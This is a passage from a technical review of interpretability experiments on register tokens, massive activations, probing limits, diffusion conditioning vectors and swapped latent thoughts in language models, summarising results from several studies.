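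Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote these massive activations only in the layer where they first appeared. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token, so lower is better. On text from Wikipedia, the unaltered model's perplexity was 5.47. It overflowed to infinity when they set the massive activations to zero, but stayed at 5.47 when they set them to their averages. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75% with zeros, but was 68.94% with the averages. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. They concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases, constants that a network adds regardless of the input.

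Normalisation helps explain how a token can become constant. Llama's version divides each number by the root mean square of the whole vector. With average massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507 among 4,096 numbers, the root mean square is about 46. The two large numbers become 55 and −32, and a 0.5 elsewhere in the vector shrinks to 0.01. In an ordinary token whose numbers are mostly around 0.5, the same number would become about 1. The information about the text in the rest of the vector therefore almost vanishes before the layer computes a key or value. Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise find that these tokens become nearly constant after normalisation, and compare the tokens to model parameters.

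Setting the two large numbers to zero lets the remaining numbers return to ordinary size after normalisation, so the token should get an ordinary key and stop being a sink. Zeroing a whole register instead leaves only the offset b, but in both cases the later layers lose a key they normally rely on.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more language models. Some of the models' perplexities on the Wikipedia text are below.

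| Model | Unaltered | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages was harmless in every model, but the effect of replacing them with zeros ranged from catastrophic to harmless. In OPT, neither replacement mattered, as with representation Q in the first section. Owen and colleagues found no clear feature that separates the models that need their massive activations from those that don't. The finding that typical values are harmless therefore generalises across models much better than the finding that zeros do damage.

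They also tested the role of normalisation by training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with its normalisation layers replaced by a function that squashes each number separately. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, so the model no longer had massive activations by their definition. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also report that changes to the normalisation can remove massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. Massive activations may be one way to make a sink's key constant, but sinks can evidently form without them.

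### An earlier test on registers

The 2024 study also includes a forerunner of the register experiment. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all the registers in DINOv2, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, barely changed:

| Registers | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 81.9 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Mean | 81.7 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 87.0 |

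These results address two weaknesses of the later study, since the classifier was much stronger and the test included the large and giant models. However, the test covered only classification and did not include registers from other images. Sun, Chen and colleagues interpreted registers as learned biases, whereas Darcet and colleagues held that they gather global information.

They found the same insensitivity in masked autoencoders, vision transformers that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Some versions have an extra token that works like a register. Fixing it at its average left accuracy at 82.6% in the base model and 85.5% in the large one, neither of which has massive activations. A register's content can therefore be dispensable even when there are no extreme values to outweigh it.

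### Registers that nobody trained

If a register mainly supplies a typical key and value, we should be able to add one without training it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues worked out how to do this by looking for the source of the long patch vectors that registers were meant to remove. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model that matches images with text, these vectors appeared after the feed-forward step in layer 6.

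A feed-forward step computes intermediate numbers, called neurons, between its two linear maps. Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the positions of the long vectors in many images, and picked the ten neurons with the highest averages in the layers before the long vectors appeared. To test whether these "register neurons" caused the long vectors, they copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector moved to the chosen patch, and so did the [CLS] token's attention. Random neurons had no such effect, even with the same high activations.

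The next step was to add an extra token to the trained model and direct the register neurons' activity there, after which the image patches no longer had long vectors. OpenCLIP's accuracy at naming objects in ImageNet stayed at 71.3% without further training. The large DINOv2 model kept its classification accuracy of 86.3%, and its segmentation score on the ADE20k data set rose from 48.2% to 49.1%, matching a model trained with registers.

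This extra token starts as a vector of zeros. Starting it with random numbers or the average patch works about as well, because its effect on attention depends mostly on the large activations it receives later. Starting a register at zero therefore does no harm if the network can fill it afterward. In the DINO experiment, Parodi and colleagues restored the zeros after every block, so whatever the network added was lost before other tokens could attend to it.

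An even simpler substitute, a set of constants, also worked. When Jiang and colleagues silenced OpenCLIP's register neurons without providing a register, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. It returned to 71.3% when they gave each attention head one constant key and one constant value, averaged from the added register over 1,000 images. The constants were the same for every image, and no token carried information from layer to layer in the register's place. The model chose a label by comparing the image's vector with vectors for written labels, so no new probe could have compensated for the change.

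### How much of the register result this explains

Several groups have found good evidence that networks need a suitable key and value, and that typical ones are adequate. This evidence includes removals that did damage and constants that repaired it. That lost attention accounts for all the damage in the zeroed DINO models is still an inference, because each of Parodi and colleagues' replacements changed the whole vector, and so changed the key and value together. One could separate the two effects by zeroing the registers while holding all attention weights at their normal values. The change in attention would be the main cause if most of the damage disappeared, and the missing values would be if it remained.

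The parallel with massive activations is also weaker for the small models than for the large ones. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, the massive activations all occur in one register. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found none in the small DINOv2 without registers, so normalisation may not suppress image-specific content there as it does in Llama. The small models' registers could be nearly constant for another reason; for example, they start from the same learned vector for every image, and the blocks may add similar updates each time. Comparing register keys and values across images would show how constant they are.

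Registers also don't seem to be pure constants. Jiang and colleagues built a single artificial register from the four trained ones in the large DINOv2 by keeping the largest number in each position. Its contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of only 0.834 with the original four's contribution, so they acknowledge that trained registers may do more than hold large activations. Untrained registers also pick up information about the image. In the large DINOv2, a linear probe on an untrained register identified the ImageNet category 84.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a central patch and 85.6% for [CLS].

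Zeros do damage because they produce a wrong key, but a donor's vector could produce a right key, draw the normal amount of attention, and still pass on misleading information about its own image. The swap causes no measured loss only if that information has little effect on the other tokens or affects them in ways that the tests don't detect.

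## Is the swapped content useless, or only unread by the tests?

Registers do contain information about the image. Parodi and colleagues could decode the image's category with probes trained on single registers, though they don't give the accuracies. Other studies suggest how high such accuracies can be, such as 84.5% for the untrained register in the large DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues found that a trained register takes over the behaviour of the long patch vectors. In another of their aircraft tests, a probe on one of those vectors identified the aircraft type 73.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for [CLS].

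The classification task in the swap experiment tested for exactly this information, and accuracy didn't fall even though the shuffled registers came from images mostly in other categories. Perhaps nothing ever uses what a register contains about its image, or perhaps the content is useful for something that classification, correspondence and segmentation don't measure.

Category information can be decodable from a register, and zeroing that register can change attention, even if the network doesn't need the information. Parodi and colleagues found that the register with the most decodable category information was also the one whose zeroing changed attention most. In the small DINOv2, zeroing the second register gave a divergence of 0.062, against 0.020 to 0.025 for the other three. In DINOv3, zeroing the third register gave 0.076, against 0.006 to 0.022 for the others. Before the swap, these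 results seemed to suggest that the network gets category information from these registers.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that different probes can reach equal accuracy on the same vector while relying on different directions in it, so their success doesn't tell us which direction the network uses, if any. Suppose two numbers in a vector both equal 1 for dogs and −1 for buses. A probe can use the first number, the second or their average, and be right every time. To find out which the network uses, we have to change each number and see how the output changes.

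The warning predates the 2026 paper, which credits it to Ravichander and colleagues and to Elazar and colleagues (2021). One safeguard is a probing control, which measures how well a probe does when there is nothing special to find, for example with random labels or random directions. If the control scores as well as the real probe, the real score means little. Another safeguard is amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, which removes a property from the vector and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. The register swap is a less selective version of this, since it removes everything specific to the image at once.

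*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows why the control matters. The experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, with 250 prompts from a navigation task and 250 from a Boolean logic task. At layer 8, changing the vector along one particular direction had a far larger effect than changing it along any of 100 random directions. That influential direction separated the two tasks with only 54.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Random directions averaged 82.5%, and a probe on the whole vector made no errors. The prompts differ so much in wording that almost any direction tells them apart, so without the control, a probe with 80% accuracy might look like a discovery. (The influential direction was about 1.5 standard deviations below the random average, so it was not unusually bad at separating the tasks. It just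 wasn't good.)

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) also found that probe scores did not significantly predict which tokens an image classifier's decision depended on. They trained a linear probe for each token position and layer to identify the image's category. They then removed tokens in order of probe score, either highest or lowest first, and measured the classifier's accuracy after each removal.

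*Lab Note*, a personal blog post, comes closest to the register experiment. It shuffled the [CLS] tokens between the images in a batch of 128, one layer at a time, in five vision transformers. Probes recovered more label information from [CLS] at deeper layers, but shuffling left accuracy unchanged until the last layers. The post concludes that the network never uses the early information. This goes a little too far, because [CLS] may recover after an early shuffle, as in Huang and Chang's counting model. The early copy would then be replaceable, but an undisturbed network might still use it.

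CLIP, one of the five models, is a clear case of unread content. The classifier in this test took only the average of CLIP's patches as its input, so shuffling the [CLS] token had little effect at any depth. Yet a probe on the final [CLS] token classified the images better than the patch average did, so the token contained more accessible label information than the classifier's own input.

Registers could also hold useful information that the tests missed, because none of Parodi and colleagues' tests took a register as input. This doesn't seem to be the explanation for categories, since accuracy hardly changed when Baxevanakis and colleagues gave their classifiers the registers too. The other tokens already supply whatever registers contain about the category. But that result covers only the category, and one might want to know other things about an image.

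### An image decoder that reads the registers

In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) tried a very different readout by training a decoder network to rebuild the original photograph from the final vectors of a frozen DINO encoder. Earlier systems of this kind, called representation autoencoders, gave the decoder only the patches. Drexlin and colleagues trained some decoders on the patches alone and others on the same patches plus the four registers. The decoder is a twelve-layer transformer that produces pixels only at the patch positions, so a register can affect the rebuilt picture only through attention.

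The encoders were the ViT-B versions of DINOv2 with registers and DINOv3. Parodi and colleagues had found registers replaceable in both models, so model size can't explain any disagreement between the studies.

The main scores below are averages over three training runs, measured on 50,000 images. FID compares the set of reconstructions with the set of originals, using the features of a standard image classifier, and lower is better. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match, and higher is better.

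| Encoder | Decoder input | FID | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Patches | 0.521 | 19.49 |
| | Patches and registers | 0.472 | 19.73 |
| DINOv3 | Patches | 0.467 | 20.30 |
| | Patches and registers | 0.442 | 20.54 |

The gains are modest but consistent. With each encoder, all three decoders that received registers had a lower FID than any of the three that didn't. Mean squared pixel error fell by 3.3% with DINOv2 and 3.0% with DINOv3. Registers also helped on images from outside the training data, lowering the FID on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, by 44% with DINOv2 and 28% with DINOv3.

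Extra tokens might help a decoder whatever they contain. Drexlin and colleagues tested this in smaller runs on 100 categories. Five learned tokens, the same for every image, lowered the FID only from 4.83 to 4.80, whereas registers lowered it from 4.84 to 4.61. Bigger decoders didn't close the gap either, although in those runs the extra input included [CLS] as well as the registers.

Much of what registers add seems to be colour. Drexlin and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict 0.573 of the variance in average colour from all the patches alone, and 0.663 when it was also given the registers. Its predictions of finer spatial patterns hardly changed. Adding shuffled registers or random vectors instead gave no such gain. The researchers also trained a decoder on the four registers alone, which recovered some of a scene's colour and texture but lost most of its objects and layout.

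### Moving the colour with the patches held fixed

A better reconstruction shows that registers are a useful input. To test how a trained decoder responds to their values, Drexlin and colleagues made a slightly warmer, more saturated copy of each of 5,000 images. For example, a mid-grey pixel with red, green and blue all at 0.50 becomes roughly 0.56, 0.49 and 0.44. They encoded both versions, then gave the decoder the original's patches with the copy's registers.

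Let dᵢ be the change in average colour between image i and its copy, and let uᵢ be the change in the reconstruction's average colour when only the registers change. Both are lists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. The response is

β = Σ (uᵢ · dᵢ) / Σ (dᵢ · dᵢ)

A decoder that ignores the registers would give β = 0, and one whose colours shift by the full amount would give β = 1. The measured value was 0.499 (95% interval 0.475 to 0.524), so changing the registers alone moved the colour about halfway, even though all 256 patches still came from the unaltered image. The coefficient describes how strongly these decoders, trained on 100 categories, respond to one mild change. It doesn't mean that registers hold half of the colour information.

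Drexlin and colleagues also passed the reconstructions to an ordinary image classifier. Swapping the registers changed how often the classifier gave the reconstruction and the original photograph the same top category by about 0.01 percentage points, which is within chance. This is unsurprising because the donor was the same photograph in different colours, but a researcher who scored the swap only by category would have called it harmless.

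They also gradually replaced the receiver's registers with registers from entirely different scenes. The brightness of the reconstruction moved towards the donor's in 19 of 20 replacements, and a measure of fine contrast did so in all 20. The 20 replacements came from only ten pairs of images, each used in both directions.

The nearest equivalent to Parodi and colleagues' comparison used 50,000 images and one fixed DINOv2 decoder. Each image kept its own patches, and only the registers changed. Some of the replacements came from a separate network that Drexlin and colleagues trained to predict an image's registers from its patches. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, split into the error in average colour and the remaining error.

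| Registers | Average colour | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 0.57 | 12.77 | 13.34 |
| Predicted from own patches | 1.64 | 13.01 | 14.65 |
| Average over training images | 4.51 | 13.54 | 18.05 |
| Predicted for another image | 6.25 | 13.87 | 20.12 |

Replacing an image's registers with another image's made the colour error eleven times as large. This also did more harm than replacing them with the average, as one would expect if the decoder relies on what the registers contain, because the average only lacks the right colour, while another image's registers contain a wrong one. In the DINO tests, however, both replacements were equally harmless.

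The decoder relies on registers for much more than the information only they can supply. The 3.3% improvement implies that decoders trained without registers had a total error of about 13.8 on this scale, far below the register decoder's 18.05 when it received averages. The patches therefore contain nearly all the colour information a decoder needs. A decoder that also receives registers in training learns to get colour largely from them, perhaps because it is easier to extract there, and then fails when they are wrong. A swap measures how much a particular readout relies on a vector, but the same information may be available elsewhere.

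These results are compatible with the register swap, because the two studies replaced registers at different points and used different readouts. Parodi and colleagues replaced them inside the encoder and scored only the other tokens. Drexlin and colleagues let the encoder run normally and changed only the final registers, just before they were passed to a decoder trained to use them. The encoder may make little use of a register's image-specific content even when a decoder can use it. Drexlin and colleagues conclude that registers may be "dispensable for classification, but not in general".

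They also partly answer whether registers matter for generating images, which Parodi and colleagues left open. They took patches from an existing image generator, which doesn't produce registers, and predicted registers from them. This lowered the FID of the generated images from 1.82 to 1.64. With one of the decoders, using the registers predicted for another image of the same category raised the FID from 1.66 to 1.80.

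To connect the two studies, one could shuffle the registers inside the encoder, as Parodi and colleagues did, and then reconstruct the image from its patches alone. If the colours shifted towards those of the donor images, it would mean that the encoder's own layers pass information about appearance from the registers to the patches, and that the three original tests missed this.

### Do larger models depend more on their registers?

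Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, give a reason to doubt that results from small models carry over to larger ones. They studied DINOv2 with registers in four sizes, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the small and base models, the [CLS] token's last attention step draws mainly on patches. In the large and giant models, it draws more on registers, though the balance in the giant model varies a lot between images.

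Since attention alone doesn't show what a token contributes, they blocked part of it. In the last layer, they let [CLS] attend only to the patches or only to the registers, and compared the outcome with the output of the full attention step. They measured the agreement with linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold one vector per image from the full step, Y one per image from the restricted step, both after subtracting the average over images:

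CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) × tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of images, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The score is 1 if the same images resemble each other at both steps.

The patches alone reproduced the full output's pattern almost perfectly in the small and base models, but not in the large and giant models. In the giant model, the registers alone came closer than the patches did. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, with one image per category, and tested it on the restricted outputs. It performed poorly on the patches alone in the two larger models.

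CKA subtracts the average, so a contribution that is identical for every image can't raise the CKA score. The registers' contribution in the giant model must therefore vary with the image. This doesn't prove that the register vectors themselves carry the information, because [CLS] could attend to constant registers in different proportions for different images, which would also make their contribution vary.

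Lappe and Giese argue that register vectors can carry image-specific information, although one measurement seems to rule this out. In the giant model, the longest register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few extreme numbers dominate this figure. For example, two invented registers, (100, 3) and (100, −3), have a cosine of 0.998, although their second numbers have opposite signs. If a later step shrinks the first number a hundredfold, they become (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8. Lappe and Giese found that the layer normalisation before the attention step scales down the extreme dimensions. The learned scale makes this possible because it has a separate factor for each dimension, whereas dividing a vector by its spread shrinks every number by the same factor. The matrices that compute keys and values can also filter out the extreme dimensions.

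For classification, the best evidence that the harmless swap carries over to larger models is still the test by Sun, Chen and colleagues. Using averaged registers barely reduced the accuracy of the large and giant models, which suggests that the giant model doesn't need its registers' image-specific content to recognise objects.

The two findings can both hold, since blocking attention is a kind of deletion. It forces [CLS] to take everything from tokens that normally supply a small part, which may produce a result unlike the network's usual output. Lappe and Giese also excluded from this comparison what [CLS] carries over from the previous layer. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, they found that the [CLS] vector is already close to its final form before the last layer. If the same is true with registers, [CLS] may already encode the category before it attends to the registers in the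 last layer, and they would only add another copy of it. This is a guess, and testing it would require a swap between images in the larger models, scored on more than categories.

### Almost parallel vectors that decide the picture

The input-specific part of a vector can matter even when the vectors for different inputs are very similar, as in diffusion transformers. These models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each of many steps. The user supplies a label for the category they want, and the model adds a learned vector for that label to a vector for the current step to get a conditioning vector c.

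Every layer uses c to rescale and shift the vectors h that represent the unfinished image:

output = γ(c) × Norm(h) + β(c), with γ(c) = W₁c and β(c) = W₂c

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and this β is a shift, unrelated to the colour coefficient above. The label reaches the image only through c. Replacing one category's vector with another's is simply how a user asks for a different picture, so these vectors could hardly be less dispensable.

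Yet the vectors for different categories are nearly parallel. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors for 1,000 ImageNet categories in six models and found average cosines between 0.900 and 0.995. In two other models, one conditioned on a person's pose and the other on a video, the figures were 0.9998 and 0.9999. Part of this similarity comes from the step vector, which all categories share. In U-Nets, an older type of diffusion model, the team found high similarity only when they included the step vector.

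A cosine near 1 also leaves more room for differences than it seems to. For two vectors a and b of equal length,

length of (a − b) = length of a × √(2 − 2 cos)

At a cosine of 0.9946, the value for the model REPA, the difference is about 10% of the vector's length. The linear maps can then enlarge it:

γ(a) − γ(b) = W₁(a − b)

The shared part cancels out. If W₁ amplifies the directions in which categories differ much more than the shared direction, the scales for two categories can be quite different. The conditioning vector also acts in every layer and at every step, and each step starts from an image that earlier steps have pushed towards the category. If each of 50 steps enlarged a difference by 5%, the difference would end up about eleven times as large. Pham and colleagues propose this kind of amplification as a hypothesis and leave a full theoretical explanation open.

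They also looked for where in the vector the category information is. In most of the ImageNet models, only 10 to 20 of the 1,152 numbers are large, and about 15 to 20 account for most of the variation. To test the importance of the rest, Pham and colleagues set numbers of different sizes to zero in REPA at every step and generated 5,000 images:

| Numbers set to zero (by absolute size) | How many | FID |
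|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.17 |
| Below 0.01 | 448 | 7.21 |
| Below 0.02 | 762 | 9.22 |
| Below 0.05 | 1,110 | 56.2 |
| Above 5 | 2 | 7.85 |
| Above 1 | 8 | 524 |

Removing 39% of the numbers had almost no effect, so many of the small ones are expendable. Removing 66% raised the FID by 29% and lowered the inception score, another measure of image quality, by 29%, which is hard to reconcile with Pham and colleagues' claim that quality is largely unaffected at that level. Size is also an imperfect guide to importance, since removing the two largest numbers did less harm than removing 762 small ones.

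Setting the eight largest numbers to zero destroyed the images, but the resulting FID of 524 could reflect an implausible vector as much as lost category information. Other evidence does place the category in the large numbers. When Pham and colleagues plotted the vectors using only their large numbers, the categories still formed separate clusters; with only the small numbers, they overlapped. A cleaner test would replace the eight largest numbers with those from another category and check whether the image changes to match.

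Conditioning vectors with a cosine of 0.995 between inputs still determine what the picture shows. In the giant DINOv2, the longest register has a cosine of 0.9989 between images, and averages can replace the registers without reducing accuracy. Similarity across inputs therefore can't show whether a network uses what is specific to one input, and neither can a successful probe. Testing this requires changing the content while keeping the readout in question the same.

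## Can the latent thoughts of language models be swapped between questions?

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Some newer models replace part of that text with latent thoughts, hidden vectors that the model passes to itself without turning them into words. In several models, one question's latent thoughts work just as well for another question. This is unexpected because developers train latent thoughts, unlike registers, to do a specific job, which is to replace written steps about the question at hand.

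### A hidden state as the next input

A language model normally writes one token at a time. Let h be the vector that its final layer produces at the last position. The model turns h into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and puts that token's input vector at the next position:

written step: h → chosen token → the token's input vector → next position

A latent step leaves out the token:

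latent step: h → next position

Hao and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) explains that feeding the hidden state h back into the model preserves information that choosing a token would discard, such as other plausible next steps. After a fixed number of latent steps, the model returns to writing tokens and gives its answer.

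A model trained only on text has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Coconut trains the model to do this in stages. Training begins with fully written solutions, then replaces the first written step with latent thoughts, then the first two, and so on. The model only has to produce the right text after the latent thoughts, and nobody specifies what they should contain.

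In the notation of the first section, x is the question, z is the sequence of thoughts, and f is the computation that produces the answer. The question's tokens stay in the context, so the answer tokens can attend to them directly, and information from x can reach the answer without passing through z.

### Exchanging thoughts on exam questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Each model used five latent thoughts. They then ran the models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and randomly swapped the latent thoughts between questions. For comparison, they also swapped written reasoning between questions. The table shows accuracy and the share of answers that changed, both in per cent.

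| Model | Written, own | Written, exchanged | Answers changed | Latent, own | Latent, exchanged | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

Llama 3 scored 60.9% with each question's own latent thoughts and 61.0% with another question's. When written reasoning was swapped instead, its score fell from 62.8% to 43.4%, and two of the other models fell to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. So these models follow written reasoning even when it comes from another question.

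Swapping latent thoughts still changed 17.9% of Llama 3's answers, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and others went from one wrong option to another. In the first section's terms, the thoughts were influential but not necessary for the score. Falcon's score dropped the most, by 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many questions this test used, so it's hard to tell whether that drop is more than chance.

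(The figure of 75.2% for Llama 2 with written reasoning may be a copying error. It is identical to Qwen's, although Llama 2 scored 31.6 points below Qwen with latent thoughts. The latent columns don't depend on it.)

The choice of data limits the result more seriously. The models learned to produce latent thoughts on logic puzzles, but the swap was tested on exam questions, many of which test knowledge that a model can recall without intermediate steps. A model's answers to such questions might not depend on its latent thoughts, even if its answers to logic puzzles do. Repeating the swap on ProntoQA's puzzles would test this possibility.

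### Two harmless swaps with different causes

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, avoided this mismatch by testing models on the kind of arithmetic word problems they had trained on. They compared two visual latent reasoners. Developers of such models render a written solution as an image of text, compress the image into a few vectors, and train a language model to produce similar vectors from the question alone. Render-of-Thought (RoT) produces 32 continuous vectors, while DLR chooses its vectors from a finite list of codes.

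The researchers kept the question in place and changed only the latent thoughts that the answer stage received. Accuracy on 300 problems, in per cent:

| Latent thoughts | RoT | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 43 | 53 |
| Another problem's | 42 | 53 |
| One fixed sequence for all problems | 43 | 53 |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 1 | 52 |
| Deleted | 1 | 51 |
| Own, but with the question removed | 2 | 1 |

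RoT's thoughts follow the same pattern as the register tokens. Swapping them for another question's has no measurable effect on accuracy, but removing them lowers it greatly. DLR does not need its thoughts at all. Individual answers also changed less often than in the MMLU test, with 98% of RoT's answers and 93% of DLR's staying the same after the swap. One point in the table is only three problems, so the one-point loss in RoT and the two-point loss in DLR don't mean much.

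RoT collapsed when given random vectors, but random registers were harmless in DINO. Parodi and colleagues had matched the mean and variance of DINO's registers, which can preserve their usual direction, while Wei and colleagues matched only the length of RoT's vectors. RoT thus seems to need vectors that point roughly the usual way, as one would expect if they worked like attention sinks. Nobody has tested this explanation in RoT.

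The two models' thoughts also differ in what they contain. Wei and colleagues used DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that turns images of text back into text, to decode the thoughts, and then checked how many arithmetic steps of the reference solution appeared in the result. From DLR's codes, they recovered 53% of the steps for the current problem. When they compared the same decoded text with another problem's solution, the figure was 13%. DLR's codes therefore contain real intermediate steps that the answer stage does not use. From RoT's thoughts, they recovered 1% in both comparisons. A harmless swap can therefore mean that the content is unread, as in DLR, or that there is hardly any content to read, as in RoT. (The second conclusion depends on the decoder. Another one might find something in RoT's vectors.)

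RoT's answers hardly depended on which problem the thoughts came from, though attention would have misleadingly suggested that they did. Of the attention that the answer tokens divided between question and thoughts, 39% went to the thoughts in RoT and 6% in DLR. Small changes to RoT's thoughts also affected the training loss slightly more than equally small changes to the question did.

Although DLR's latent codes contribute little, learning to produce them seems to have improved the model's weights, and the improvement remains when the answer stage no longer receives the codes. DLR still solved 51% of its 300 test problems after the researchers deleted its codes, while the same base model, fine-tuned to answer directly, solves 26.2% of the full set of 1,319. The comparison is rough because the problem sets differ. Wei and colleagues also had to train their own copy of DLR, which scored 53%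 on the 300 problems but only 44% on the full set. That gap is larger than random sampling would usually produce, but even 44% is well above 26.2%.

### The question stays in view

Wei and colleagues explain both failures by what the training objective rewards. In simplified form, models like RoT and DLR minimise

loss = −log p(y | x, z) + λ × mismatch(z, c)

where y is the correct answer and c is a written solution. The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer after receiving both the question and the thoughts. The second is small when the thoughts match the solution, and λ sets its weight. Neither term requires the answer to depend on the thoughts.

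Suppose the answer stage gives the same probabilities whatever thoughts it receives, as long as they are thoughts that the model could produce for some question:

p(y | x, z) = p(y | x, z′)

Such a model can still lower the first term by working out the answer from x, and the second by producing thoughts that match the solution, even though they have no effect on the answer. The condition covers only thoughts the model could produce, so a model that meets it might break down without any thoughts, as RoT does, or work as before, as DLR does.

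The argument shows that the objective permits this outcome, but not that training must produce it. If the thoughts made the correct answer easier to predict, the first term would reward the model for using them. The thoughts could help when a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass, because each latent step sends the result through all the layers again. A model is less likely to learn to use its thoughts if the question alone is enough to predict the answer, or if the thoughts are too poor to help. The first condition probably holds for many MMLU questions, and the second seems to hold for RoT.

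### When every input gets the same thoughts

A swap replaces the latent thoughts for one input, g(x), with those for another, g(x′). If the model produces nearly the same thoughts for every input, the swap has almost no effect, even if the answer stage depends heavily on them.

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that latent thoughts at the same position in the sequence were very similar across examples and tasks in three models that answer questions about images. The models, Monet, LVR and Mirage, use latent thoughts in place of helper images, such as an enlarged view of the relevant part of a picture. The researchers collected thoughts from 100 examples across five data sets for Monet and LVR, and from a route-planning task for Mirage. The thoughts also became more alike as the sequence went on, from the second thought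 in LVR and by about the fifth in Monet. Ordinary text and image tokens did not converge this way.

Vectors with high cosine similarity can still differ in ways that matter, as the conditioning vectors of diffusion models showed, so Li and colleagues also replaced all of Monet's thoughts, at every position and for every example, with a single vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others. In Mirage, random vectors with the usual mean and spread were similarly harmless. Only vectors with values close to zero did serious damage, and only in one of two versions of the model, which began to repeat itself.

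They then gave a model Monet's thoughts in place of the images and asked it 30 new questions about the same regions. Its answers were less accurate than guesses made from the text of the questions alone. With the images, Monet got 23 of the 30 right. The thoughts evidently did not contain the visual details they were supposed to preserve.

Kshirsagar, an independent researcher, reports even more uniform latent thoughts in a chess model. He fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions, each with a recommended move and a written analysis in five parts. Following Coconut's recipe, he replaced the first two parts with four latent thoughts. He then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its output. Illegal moves got the lowest score, and legal moves scored higher the better a chess engine rated them.

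He tested the model on 100 positions before and after reinforcement learning, and later tested the second version on 1,000. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal.

| Thoughts | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| Average over 30 other positions | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
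| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Removed, with padding tokens instead | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

Kshirsagar substituted an average for the model's thoughts, which is not a true swap because the thoughts never came from a single other board position. In one way this is a harsher test, because he put the same average vector in all four places, although the four thoughts for a single board position normally differ a good deal, with cosines of 0.31 to 0.64. Each thought was nearly the same across board positions, with an average cosine of about 0.99, so the model had more or less learned four fixed vectors that it produced regardless of the board position.

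After reinforcement learning, the model also chose the same move, legal or not, in 92 of 100 positions whether it used its own thoughts or the average. Removing the thoughts lowered the score on the larger set by 2.0 points, a small but probably real drop (p = 0.021). Padding did more harm than removal, perhaps because the model normally ignores padding tokens but had to attend to them here.

Replacing the latent thoughts with zeros disrupted text generation in general, not just the chess. On the 1,000 positions, only 19% of the outputs still had the required format and contained a readable move. Mirage's repetition under near-zero values looks like the same sort of failure, so it is weak evidence about what the thoughts had contributed.

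Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning improved the model's weights during training and that the model doesn't use its latent thoughts when it plays. His data fit that conclusion, as do DLR's results with its codes deleted. But he trained each version only once, and the thoughts may have been of little use for the task. The model matched the chess engine's first choice in only 9 to 10% of positions, both before and after reinforcement learning. The model can also check whether a move is legal against the position, which is still in the prompt.

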